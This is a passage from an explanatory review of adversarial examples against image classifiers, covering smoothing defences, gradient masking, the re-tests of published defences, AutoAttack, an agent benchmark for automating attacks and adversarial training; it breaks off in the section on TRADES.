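# Smoothing-based and alternative defences against adversarial examples in neural networks

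## What adversarial examples are and what smoothing means

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered within a small set limit so that a neural network misclassifies it. The input is usually a photograph. The original and the altered copy look the same to a person, but a network that labels the original correctly mislabels the copy, often with high confidence. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named such inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network assign an image to a chosen class, and found an adversarial example close to every sample they tried, on every network they studied. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, credit Battista Biggio and colleagues with independently finding the same weakness in neural networks and in support vector machines, an older kind of classifier.

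These changes reduce accuracy more than random noise does. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues needed changes of only about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, to bring a small network's accuracy to zero. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the digits became hard to read, but 51% still received the right label.

Some people study adversarial examples because they run a spam or malware filter and have real opponents. Others want to know how a system behaves at its worst, which random testing shows poorly. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion trials. Still others treat adversarial examples as a sign that networks and people recognise objects differently.

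One large family of defences makes the network's output change slowly around each input, which is commonly called "smoothing". Other defences clean the image before it reaches the network, copy parts of the eye or the early visual cortex, or train the network to match recorded brain activity.

### Classifiers, gradients and layers

An image classifier takes a list of numbers and returns one score for each class. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers. Researchers usually scale these to lie between 0 and 1. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest score. The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, and an attack succeeds when it makes the margin negative.

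During training, backpropagation computes how the loss, a number that measures the network's error, would change with each weight. It can also compute how the loss changes with each input value. The result is the gradient with respect to the input, a list of 3,072 numbers that each give the rate at which the loss rises as one colour value rises. Anyone with a copy of the network can obtain this gradient with about as much computation as one training step on one image.

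A deep network computes its scores layer by layer. Each layer turns the vector of activations from the layer below into a new vector, which is that layer's representation of the image, often written φ(x). The last layer usually only takes weighted sums of the representation below it.

### Threat models and measures of accuracy

Researchers can only claim that a defence resists a stated kind of attack. Carlini and colleagues call the description of that attack a threat model and divide it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular label (a targeted attack). The capabilities are usually expressed as a perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. In the ℓ∞ norm the budget limits the change to any single colour value, and in the ℓ2 norm it limits the Euclidean length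 of the whole change. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, describe ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255 as the most common choice for CIFAR-10. This allows each colour value in an 8-bit image to change by up to 8 of its 255 steps. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, researchers often use 4/255, as *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) does.

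A white-box attacker has the network and all its weights, while a black-box attacker can at most send queries. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming a white-box attacker, because a defence that withstands one also withstands a black-box attacker, but not necessarily the reverse. The defender may keep some things secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each image, but not the method. An attacker without access to the network can still use a transfer attack, which makes examples on one network and uses them against another. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves, trained a network on each, and made adversarial examples for one network. After they strengthened these examples somewhat, the other network misclassified 43% of them, compared with 2.7% of images with random noise of the same strength.

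All of this concerns changes to an input after training. An attacker may instead corrupt the training data, which researchers call poisoning, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a defence against one need not help against the other. The same work describes the norm limit as a threat model rather than a complete theory of perceptual similarity. For example, shifting a whole picture by one pixel can make a huge difference in ℓ2 but be invisible to a viewer. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits match real threats badly, but defend them by arguing that a network that fails under such a narrow limit will almost certainly fail under a more realistic one.

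Three measures of accuracy recur in this literature. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a given attack. A better attack might break more images, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one. Certified accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly with a guarantee, proved or holding with stated confidence, that no change within the budget alters the answer. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy. If robust accuracy under an attack is 50% and certified accuracy is 30%, the true value lies between the two. Brau and colleagues add that a guarantee alone shows only that an answer is stable. A stable answer may still be wrong, so certified accuracy counts an image only if the label is also correct.

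### Projected gradient descent

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form given in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). Under an ℓ∞ budget, it runs as follows.

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at the current point.
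3. Move every colour value by a fixed step α, up where its gradient entry is positive and down where it is negative.
4. Project the result back into the allowed set: clip any value that has moved more than ε from the original, and any that has left the valid range.
5. Repeat from step 2.

As a formula, with Π for the projection, L for the loss and y for the correct label,

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign ∇ₓL(xₜ, y) ).

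Despite the word "descent" in its name, the attack increases the loss. For norms other than ℓ∞, the attacker replaces the sign of the gradient with the direction of steepest ascent in that norm. For ℓ2, this is the gradient scaled to unit length.

PGD grew out of the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) and which takes a single step of size ε. It made one undefended MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Here ε was 0.25, a large budget that suits nearly black-and-white digits. PGD's extra steps strengthen the attack against networks trained to resist it, because they search more effectively. Mądry and colleagues trained such a network on CIFAR-10, with a clean accuracy of 87.3%. With a budget of 8/255, the same network's accuracy was 56.1% under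 the single-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

Mądry and colleagues also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though isolated points with higher loss might exist that such attacks rarely reach. Partly for that reason, current rankings rely on AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, three of which follow gradients and one of which only queries the network. A fixed set does not replace an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the particular defence. Some defences make the gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples, a problem called gradient masking.

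### Why many tiny changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as rare pockets in the space of images, too improbable for random sampling to find. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation, that a network's ordinary linear behaviour is enough to cause them.

Take a classifier with a single score, a weighted sum of the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, which answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Let every weight be either +0.01 or −0.01. The attacker raises each value whose weight is negative and lowers each value whose weight is positive, by 8/255 each time. One such change shifts the score by about 0.0003. But all 3,072 shifts have the same sign, and together they come to

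3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

When each value in a picture shifts by 8/255 in the worst-case direction, a picture with a "cat" score of 0.9 is classified as a dog. If the direction of each shift is random instead, most of the shifts cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.017, some 55 times less. Random noise is therefore a poor test of robustness, and it becomes a poorer one as images get larger, because the worst-case change in the score grows with the number of values while the random change grows only with its square root.

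For a network that is not linear, the same calculation applies to its local slope. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, derive the general form. If the attacker may make any change δ whose ℓp norm is at most ε, the loss rises by approximately

ε · ‖∇ₓL‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The norm with index q is the dual of the attacker's norm. Against an ℓ∞ attacker it is ℓ1, the sum of the absolute gradient entries, because the attacker can change every input coordinate by the full budget. Against an ℓ2 attacker it is ℓ2. In the linear example, the ℓ1 norm of the weights is 30.72, and 30.72 × 8/255 gives the earlier value of 0.96. The rule is exact for that example because the model is linear, and it is a first-order approximation for nonlinear models.

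The approximation's accuracy depends on the budget and the network. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that it closely predicted the damage in the networks they trained. In a study of stronger attacks, Mądry and colleagues found that some successful changes pointed against the gradient at the original image, and that the changes agreed less with that gradient as the budget grew. The formula is best used to explain why undefended networks are so fragile. A small gradient at one point does not prove that a network is robust.

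Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also corrected the estimate of how vulnerability depends on image size. Networks normally start with smaller weights when they have more inputs. When this is taken into account, first-order vulnerability grows with the square root of the input dimension. The researchers proved this for most common architectures at initialization, and observed that the dependence persisted after ordinary training but faded under strong gradient penalties. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that a deep network, unlike a linear classifier, can in principle keep its output nearly constant around each training image and still give different answers to different images, but ordinary training does not encourage this.

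### Budgets in different norms

An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image to change by up to 8/255 at once. If they all change by that much, the Euclidean length of the change is √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows only about 2.3/255 per value when the change is spread evenly over the image, but it allows a single value to change by half the full range, about sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit. Each budget permits images that the other forbids. A robust accuracy of 60% under one and 50% under the other therefore does not show which network is harder to fool.

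Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest the conversion ε_p = ε∞ · d^(1/p) for an image with d values, which keeps the typical change per value constant and gives the same 1.74. The two budgets are still not equivalent, because the ℓ2 ball of radius 1.74 contains every image in the ℓ∞ box and many others. The converted ℓ2 budget also grows with image size. An ImageNet picture at the usual resolution has 150,528 values, so the apparently stricter ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 allows a Euclidean change of about 6.1.

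Even within one norm, robust accuracy at a single budget ε can mislead. *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier* (Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues, 2020) defines a correctly classified image's radius of robustness as the size of the smallest change that flips the classifier's answer. It notes that some images must have small radii in any classifier, because the border between two classes has to lie somewhere. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of images whose radius exceeds ε, and when it is plotted against ε, the curves of two networks may cross. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) measured whole curves and found that moving ε away from the customary value changed the rank of 17 CIFAR-10 defences by at least five places under ℓ2.

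### Lipschitz constants and margins

The gradient describes a function's slope at one point. The Lipschitz constant bounds it over a region. A score function F has Lipschitz constant L if L is the smallest number for which

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs. That is the global constant. A local constant asks the same only of inputs within some distance of a given image.

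L and the margin together determine how large a change the classifier is guaranteed to withstand. Suppose a classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of a single score, which is 0.5 for this image. An attacker must move the score by 0.5 to flip the answer. A change of size ε moves it by at most L · ε, so no change smaller than 0.5/L can succeed. The linear classifier above has L = 30.72 in the ℓ∞ norm, which protects this image up to about 4/255. With many classes, two scores can move towards each other, so Brau and colleagues divide the margin by √2 · L to get the safe radius in the ℓ2 norm.

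Neither the Lipschitz constant nor the margin means much alone. Dividing all of a network's scores by 1,000 divides both by 1,000, so each image is exactly as easy to attack as before. A classifier that answers "cat" to every image is perfectly smooth, with a Lipschitz constant of zero, and no attack can change its answer, but it is right on only 10% of CIFAR-10. When Mądry and colleagues used PGD to adversarially train networks that were too small, the networks learned to output one fixed class, although they could learn the ordinary task well.

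A one-dimensional example shows how much local and global estimates can differ. Let the score be tanh(10x), which is steep at zero and almost flat elsewhere, and place an input at x = 1. The answer flips at x = 0, so the true radius is 1. The global Lipschitz constant is 10 and the margin is about 1, so the guaranteed safe radius is 0.1, which is correct but ten times smaller than the true radius. The slope at x = 1 is less than one ten-millionth, so extrapolating from it would wrongly put the boundary millions of units away. The local constant between 0.5 and 1.5 is about 0.002, which is small enough to show that no change of up to 0.5 flips the answer.

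The global constant is also hard to find for deep networks. Szegedy and colleagues bounded it layer by layer, since a network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. For AlexNet, a leading image classifier at the time, their bounds for the eight weighted layers range from 2.75 to 11 and multiply to roughly 790,000. They noted that such a large bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist, but a small enough bound would rule them out.

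### Three kinds of smoothing, and blurring

Authors use "smoothing a classifier" for at least three operations.

Smoothing can mean keeping the gradient of the loss with respect to the input small near the data. Training penalises this gradient at or around the training images but does not constrain the function elsewhere. The effect may not carry over fully to new images: Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found a marked difference between gradient sizes on training and test images. Adversarial training, which trains the network against its own worst-case inputs, is also smoothing in this sense. Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, show that to first order its objective splits into the ordinary loss, which positions the border between classes, and a penalty on the dual norm of the input gradient, which flattens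 the function around the data.

**A bounded Lipschitz constant** limits how much the network's output can change relative to a change in its input. The designer builds this bound into the network by limiting how much each layer can amplify a change, so it holds for every possible input, including random noise. A single run of the network then yields a safe radius around an input, within which the predicted class cannot change. The drawback is that the function cannot be steep anywhere, even in regions that contain no natural images.

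**Averaging over noise** makes the predictions smooth even if the network itself is not. To classify an image, the defender adds random noise to it many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and takes the most common answer. If an attacker shifts the image slightly, the noisy copies shift with it, but the old and new distributions of copies largely overlap, so the vote can change only a little. This differs from merely training on noisy images. Goodfellow and colleagues tried that on MNIST, with noise as large as the changes the attacker was allowed to make, and the networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial digits, compared with 17.9% for the same kind of network after adversarial training.

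Blurring an image averages neighbouring pixels within one picture, whereas all three kinds of smoothing concern how the output varies from one picture to another. If the weights of the linear classifier alternate in sign like a chessboard, the attacker's pattern alternates too, and a blur cancels most of it. If all the weights have the same sign, the attacker brightens or darkens the whole image by 8/255. A blur leaves that shift unchanged, so the score still moves by 0.96. Whether a blur helps depends on which patterns the network is sensitive to, and an attacker who knows about the blur can choose a pattern that the blur doesn't remove.

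### The geometry of representations

Defences also change the network's internal representations of images. The simplest measurement is the distance between the representation of an altered image, φ(x + δ), and that of the original, φ(x). This distance is hard to interpret on its own, because a layer can double all its activations without consequence if the next layer halves them. Researchers therefore compare it with other distances in the same layer, such as the distance between two different images of a cat or between a cat and a dog. Many people in computer vision had used distance between representations as a stand-in for perceived similarity. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded early on from such comparisons that this fails if two images that no viewer can tell apart land in the regions of different classes.

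The category manifold for cats is the set of representations of all cat pictures, in every pose and light. In early layers, the manifolds of different categories are tangled together. Two manifolds are linearly separable if a hyperplane, or flat boundary, can be placed with one manifold entirely on each side. The last layer can only form flat boundaries, so good accuracy on clean images requires its input to be close to linearly separable. Robustness also requires representations to be far enough from the boundary. If an image's representation lies at distance r from the boundary, and the layers up to that point have Lipschitz constant K, an attacker must change the image by at least r/K to cross the boundary. Two networks can separate the same categories equally well but differ greatly in r, K or both.

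Salvatore and colleagues use a similar term, "perceptual manifold", for a set of images rather than activations. The set contains every image, natural or not, that a network assigns to one class with high confidence (above 90% in most of their work). The perceptual manifold for cats therefore includes any static that the network confidently classifies as a cat.

### Which defences smooth

Some defences make the network's output change slowly as the input changes. These are adversarial training, Lipschitz penalties, Lipschitz-bounded networks and randomised smoothing, which is the voting scheme above. Other defences instead purify the input with an image-generating model, place a model of the retina or the primary visual cortex in front of the network, combine several resolutions in one ensemble, or train on brain recordings.

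The two groups overlap. A purifier typically adds random noise before removing it, which is similar to averaging over noise. A network trained to match brain activity may end up with smaller gradients, even though the training does not target them. Smoothing also does not always protect a network. Defensive distillation trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. Helland and VanHoudnos class it as a smoothness penalty but note that it is well known to fail against adversarial examples.

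## The 2018 re-test of nine published defences

Defensive distillation was one of many defences that looked strong until someone designed an attack for it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined how common this was. They selected the nine papers accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. They excluded two papers with provable guarantees and one that claimed only black-box security. Each attack kept to the threat model in the defence's own paper, so a successful attack contradicted the paper's claim.

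Seven of the nine defences relied on gradient masking. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and the attacks did not reduce their accuracy below the published figures.

| Defence | What it does | Dataset and budget | Accuracy in the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% |
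| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Detects altered images by their distances to neighbouring inputs | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 5% |
| Input transformations | Crop, compress or rebuild the image | ImageNet, small ℓ2 budget | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Randomly switches off neurons | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% |
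| PixelDefend | Moves the image to a more probable one nearby | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a similar one from an image generator | MNIST, small ℓ2 budget | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on PGD examples | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Adds examples made on an earlier network | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.015 | 15% |

The budget of 0.031 is roughly 8/255. Three of the papers also combined their defence with adversarial training, but the table gives the result for the defence alone.

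### Why adversarial training held up

Adversarial training keeps the network differentiable and attacks it with PGD throughout training, so a tester who follows the gradient repeats an attack the network was trained to withstand. Athalye and colleagues still found adversarial examples for about half of the images, similar to what Mądry and colleagues had reported. This suggests that the gradients were still useful for finding adversarial examples.

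A paper could pass this test with a weak defence if it reported the weakness correctly. The paper on cascade adversarial training, for example, claimed only 16% accuracy at a budget of 0.015, while the network of Mądry and colleagues kept more than 70% at the same budget.

Adversarial training also depends on the strength of the attack it uses. Buckman and colleagues trained their thermometer-encoding network against their own attack and reported 80% robust accuracy. Athalye and colleagues got the same result with that attack, then reduced accuracy to 30% with a different one. Adversarial training without the encoding did better, at about 50%.

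### A flat gradient can hide a cliff

Suppose that a network's "cat" score depends on one input value x through a steep sigmoid,

s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1000(x − t))),

which climbs from 0 to 1 around the threshold t. For an image with x = t + 0.02, the score is almost exactly 1 and the gradient is about 0.000002. But a step of 0.03, which a budget of 8/255 allows, takes x to 0.01 below the threshold, where the score is 0.00005 and the answer has flipped. The slope at the threshold itself is 250. A flat gradient at one point therefore does not show that the function is smooth across the budget.

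PGD under an ℓ∞ budget uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient with the right sign would still guide it. But in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the score above rounds to exactly 1 and the computed gradient becomes exactly 0, which leaves the attack with no direction. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this in a published CIFAR-10 network whose class scores were so large that almost every gradient entry came out as zero. Dividing all the scores by a constant made PGD effective again without changing any of the network's decisions.

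### Three sources of masking

**Non-differentiable steps.** Thermometer encoding with ten levels turns the value 0.66 into 1111110000. The code jumps only when the value crosses a level, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues get around this with a method they call backward pass differentiable approximation. They run the image through the real defence to get its answer, but replace the non-differentiable step with a similar smooth function when they compute the gradient. The sigmoid above could be replaced by a gentler one with a slope factor of 10, whose slope at the same point is about 2.5, with the correct sign.

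Many defences first pass the image through a preprocessor g, such as JPEG compression, whose output closely resembles its input. The simplest stand-in for g is then the identity function. For a classifier f, this gives

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x).

These gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. The attack must still use the real defence in the forward pass. When the stand-in replaced the defence in both passes, the attack was useless against PixelDefend and many times weaker against thermometer encoding.

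**Randomness.** Some defences draw new random numbers each time they classify an image. A gradient from one draw describes a version of the network that the next run will not use. The attacker can instead average the gradient over k draws, a method called expectation over transformation:

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x)),

where t is the random transformation and tᵢ is one draw of it. Ten draws per step gave useful gradients against stochastic activation pruning, which its inventors had tested only with single-step attacks. The inventors of random resizing and padding had attacked a small fixed set of resizing patterns, which left an accuracy of 32.8%. They had dismissed an attack over many more patterns as computationally impossible. Averaging over random draws reduced the accuracy to zero, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an image as broken only if the network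 misclassified it ten times out of ten.

A defence that cleans the image in many rounds can make gradients vanish or explode, as in a very deep network, because the gradient has to pass back through every round. Over 100 rounds, a gradient multiplied by 0.9 each time shrinks to less than 0.00003 of its original size, while one multiplied by 1.1 grows almost 14,000-fold. To avoid this, the attacker can write the image x as h(z), where h produces only images that the cleaning step g leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z). The attacker then searches over z instead of x, and the gradient no longer has to pass through the cleaning rounds.

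This reasoning can fall short in practice, as it did with Defense-GAN. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs, which a perfect cleaning step would leave unchanged. The actual cleaning step was imperfect and sometimes altered them enough to make the attack fail. The researchers then used a differentiable stand-in for the cleaning step, but this attack succeeded on only 45% of images, so Defense-GAN was the one defence they broke only partly. PixelDefend's cleaning step uses a similar loop, but an attack using the identity stand-in reduced its accuracy from the claimed 46% to 9%.

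The researchers needed none of these techniques to defeat the detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality. It failed to detect high-confidence adversarial examples that they had made on the undefended network without using any knowledge of the detector.

### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list several results that should make a tester suspect the attack rather than credit the defence:

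- A single-step attack beats an iterative one. The iterative attack searches more thoroughly, so it has probably become stuck.
- A query-based or transfer attack beats a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker has strictly more information.
- Accuracy stays above zero at an unlimited budget. An attacker could then replace the whole picture with one from another class, which would fool any classifier that does not give every image the same answer.
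- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack missed.
- A much larger budget does not raise the attack's success rate.

The original results for thermometer encoding contained one of these signs. Examples transferred from another network reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack, which should have been stronger, left it at 80%. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that these signs may not be present in every case of masking, so a defence that shows none of them still needs to be tested with an adaptive attack.

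### The 2020 re-test of thirteen defences

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that almost no defence papers used adaptive attacks in 2017, a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. To see whether this had solved the problem, they re-tested thirteen defences from three leading conferences, choosing ones that illustrated different ideas. They circumvented all thirteen, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of a baseline model.

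No new attack techniques were necessary. Many of the original papers reused an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adjusting it for the new one. Others combined several loss terms into an objective that was hard to optimise, or used a loss whose maximum was not an adversarial example, so that even a perfect optimiser would have failed. Tramèr and colleagues made their attacks simpler than the ones they replaced, and as close as possible to plain gradient ascent on a well-chosen loss. Against defences that detect adversarial examples, they often picked a natural image from another class and altered the input until its representation at an inner layer matched that image's.

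They also found that many combinations of a new defence with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, as had happened with thermometer encoding. They concluded only that nobody had yet supported the underlying ideas with a strong enough test, not that the ideas were worthless. Because no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences, they also concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

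One of the thirteen defences, k-winners-take-all, masks gradients by design. It keeps the k largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A slight change in the image alters which activations are kept, which makes the output jump, almost the opposite of smoothing. The gradient at one point is therefore a poor guide to the function nearby.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to need no tuning. They noted that even researchers who tried to follow the 2019 guidelines of Carlini, Athalye and colleagues could fail to evaluate their defences properly. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts a defence as broken on an image if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that start with a large step, halve it when progress stalls and resume from the best point so far. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change to the image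 that changes the network's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help, using only the network's scores.

The two PGD versions maximise different losses. One uses cross-entropy, the standard training loss, which large scores can flatten. The other uses the difference of logits ratio,

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3)),

where z_y is the score of the correct class and z_(1) and z_(3) are the highest and third-highest scores. The numerator is the margin. Multiplying all the scores by a constant changes the numerator and denominator equally, so it cannot mask the gradient of this loss. On the network with the oversized scores, the cross-entropy attack left accuracy at 79.7% and the DLR attack reduced it to 41.2%. On another, the figures were 89.5% and 0%.

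Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent defence papers. For all but one, it found a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported. The gap exceeded 10 percentage points for thirteen models and 30 points for eight. They recommended it as a minimal test for any new defence and did not present it as the strongest possible attack.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues built a public leaderboard, *RobustBench*, on this test. It excludes networks whose gradients are generally zero, networks that use randomness, and networks that run an optimisation loop while classifying. These exclusions correspond closely to the three sources of masking from 2018. They keep the ranking reliable but leave many purifiers and noise-based defences without a standard score.

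AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. It reduced the robust accuracy of a network with k-winners-take-all from a reported 52.4% to 18.5%. In Croce and Hein's tests, the best of the three gradient-based attacks left this network's accuracy at 32.3%, while Square Attack alone reduced it to 20.4%. Croce and colleagues took this gap as a warning sign, restarted Square Attack 30 times instead of running it once, and reduced accuracy to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points further than the gradient-based attacks did.

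### Smoothing the loss to attack it

An attacker can also deal with a rugged loss by smoothing it. Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, add Gaussian noise to the current image m times and follow the average gradient:

ω = (1/m) Σᵢ ∇ₓL(x + ηᵢ, y), with each ηᵢ drawn from N(0, σ²I).

In the sigmoid example, averaging over noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 smooths the steep step into a slope of about 12 at the image. Only about one noisy copy in twenty lands on the steep part, so the attacker needs many copies. Averaging gradients would fail against a perfect step, because its slope is zero on both sides. The attacker would then need a differentiable approximation of the step or would have to compare scores rather than gradients.

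Loss smoothing averages over neighbouring images, so it also works on deterministic defences. Averaging over a defence's randomness improves the gradient estimate only at a single image. An attacker can do both against a randomised defence with a rugged loss.

Eustratiadis and colleagues tried the method on four randomised and two deterministic defences. On CIFAR-10, with 100 steps of PGD, smoothing lowered the accuracy of all six by 1.4 to 21 percentage points. The accuracy of their own network with k-winners-take-all fell from 48.2% to 30.7%. The randomised defences had already been tested against attacks that average over randomness, so that precaution alone had not been enough.

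### Where AutoAttack alone falls short

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews later work on weaknesses in standard testing. By its account, Li and colleagues showed in 2025 that TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, can mask gradients under certain training settings. Even a defence from the family that survived in 2018 may therefore still need checking. Guo and colleagues described a different failure, in which one term of the attack's loss has a much larger gradient than another and pulls the search in a poor direction. An attack that treats the terms separately was stronger than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. Kassis and colleagues found in 2025 that diffusion-based purifiers had appeared robust because testers computed gradients incorrectly and sampled too little of the randomness.

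Talluri's software also checks for gradient masking before running computationally intensive attacks. Talluri reports that 92% of the configurations it flagged did have masking, but this figure does not measure how many masked defences it missed. The software's faster screening measure, based on how well a network separates classes in its representations, ranked models in much the same order as AutoAttack. These results are self-reported in a single-author preprint. Talluri notes that evidence for the screening measure comes only from convolutional networks, so it may be less reliable for other designs. A ranking that agrees with AutoAttack's would also share some of AutoAttack's mistakes.

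### Automating adaptive attacks

*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes an early step towards automation, in which a program assembles an ensemble of attacks from AutoAttack's components. Such a method can find a better mixture of known attacks, but an adaptive attack may require someone to read the defence's code and write a new gradient or loss for it.

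*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can do that work. In this benchmark, an agent (a language model that can write and run code) receives a defence's source code and 1,000 images to attack. The benchmark contains 51 implementations from research repositories and 24 from a self-study course. The course's defences also come from the literature, but their code is much cleaner. An attack counts as successful if it reduces accuracy to less than half of the clean accuracy.

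Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the 51 research implementations and 13 of the 24 exercises. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke only 6 of the research implementations but 18 of the exercises, so success on the exercises' tidy code was a poor guide to success on real research code. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version.

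The agent worked in four stages. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it ran 31 of the 51 defences correctly, obtained usable gradients for 22, made a single-step attack work on 13 and made an iterative attack work on 11. In one case it wrote a stand-in gradient that returned the sum of the input pixels. This ran without error but gave the attack no useful direction. When a defence masked its gradients, the agent never found a correct fix. Supplying a published attack on the same defence did not significantly improve its success rate.

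These results fit Tramèr and colleagues' view that adaptive attacks are hard to automate, but the models tested date from early 2025. Carlini and colleagues note that agents' scores on a software-repair benchmark had risen from 4% to 55% in under a year, so later models may do much better. They also caution that a success in their own benchmark does not prove that the original defence is broken, because some of their implementations are simplified or use poor settings.

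## Adversarial training

Adversarial training generates adversarial images during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. The method remained effective in the 2018 re-test, and the most robust networks on RobustBench still use it. It counts as a smoothing defence because a network that correctly classifies every altered version of an image within the budget gives them all the same label.

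### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues instead minimise the loss after the worst change that the budget allows:

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

The inner maximisation attacks the current network, and the outer minimisation trains the network against that attack. One training step on CIFAR-10 runs as follows.

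1. Draw a batch of labelled images and move each one to a random point within 8/255 of the original.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run seven steps of PGD, each of size 2/255, to raise the loss.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images with their original labels, and its gradient with respect to the weights.
4. Change the weights slightly to lower this loss.

The attack on the next batch uses the updated network, so the adversarial examples change along with the weights. The network never trains on unaltered images.

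Step 3 treats the altered images as constants, although they depend on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this because it shows that the gradient of the maximum loss with respect to the weights equals the gradient of the loss at the maximising image, with that image held fixed. The theorem requires a smooth loss and an exact maximum, but the loss of real networks is not smooth and PGD only approximates the maximum. Mądry and colleagues nevertheless saw the adversarial loss fall consistently during training.

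PGD reached similar losses from different starting points, but the maxima it found were about as far apart as random points in the allowed box, and in nearly perpendicular directions. Each time an image is used in training, PGD starts from a new random point, so training covers many directions over time.

Each attack step requires its own forward and backward pass through the network. A training step with ten attack steps takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

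Robust classification also needs a larger network. A simple boundary that separates a set of points may still cut through the boxes of allowed perturbations around them, and a boundary that avoids all the boxes has to be more complicated. Mądry and colleagues widened their CIFAR-10 network tenfold for this reason. It reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training.

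### TRADES

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) divides the errors of an attacked classifier into natural errors, where the classifier gets an image wrong even without an attack, and boundary errors, where it gets the unattacked image right but the image lies within ε of the decision boundary.

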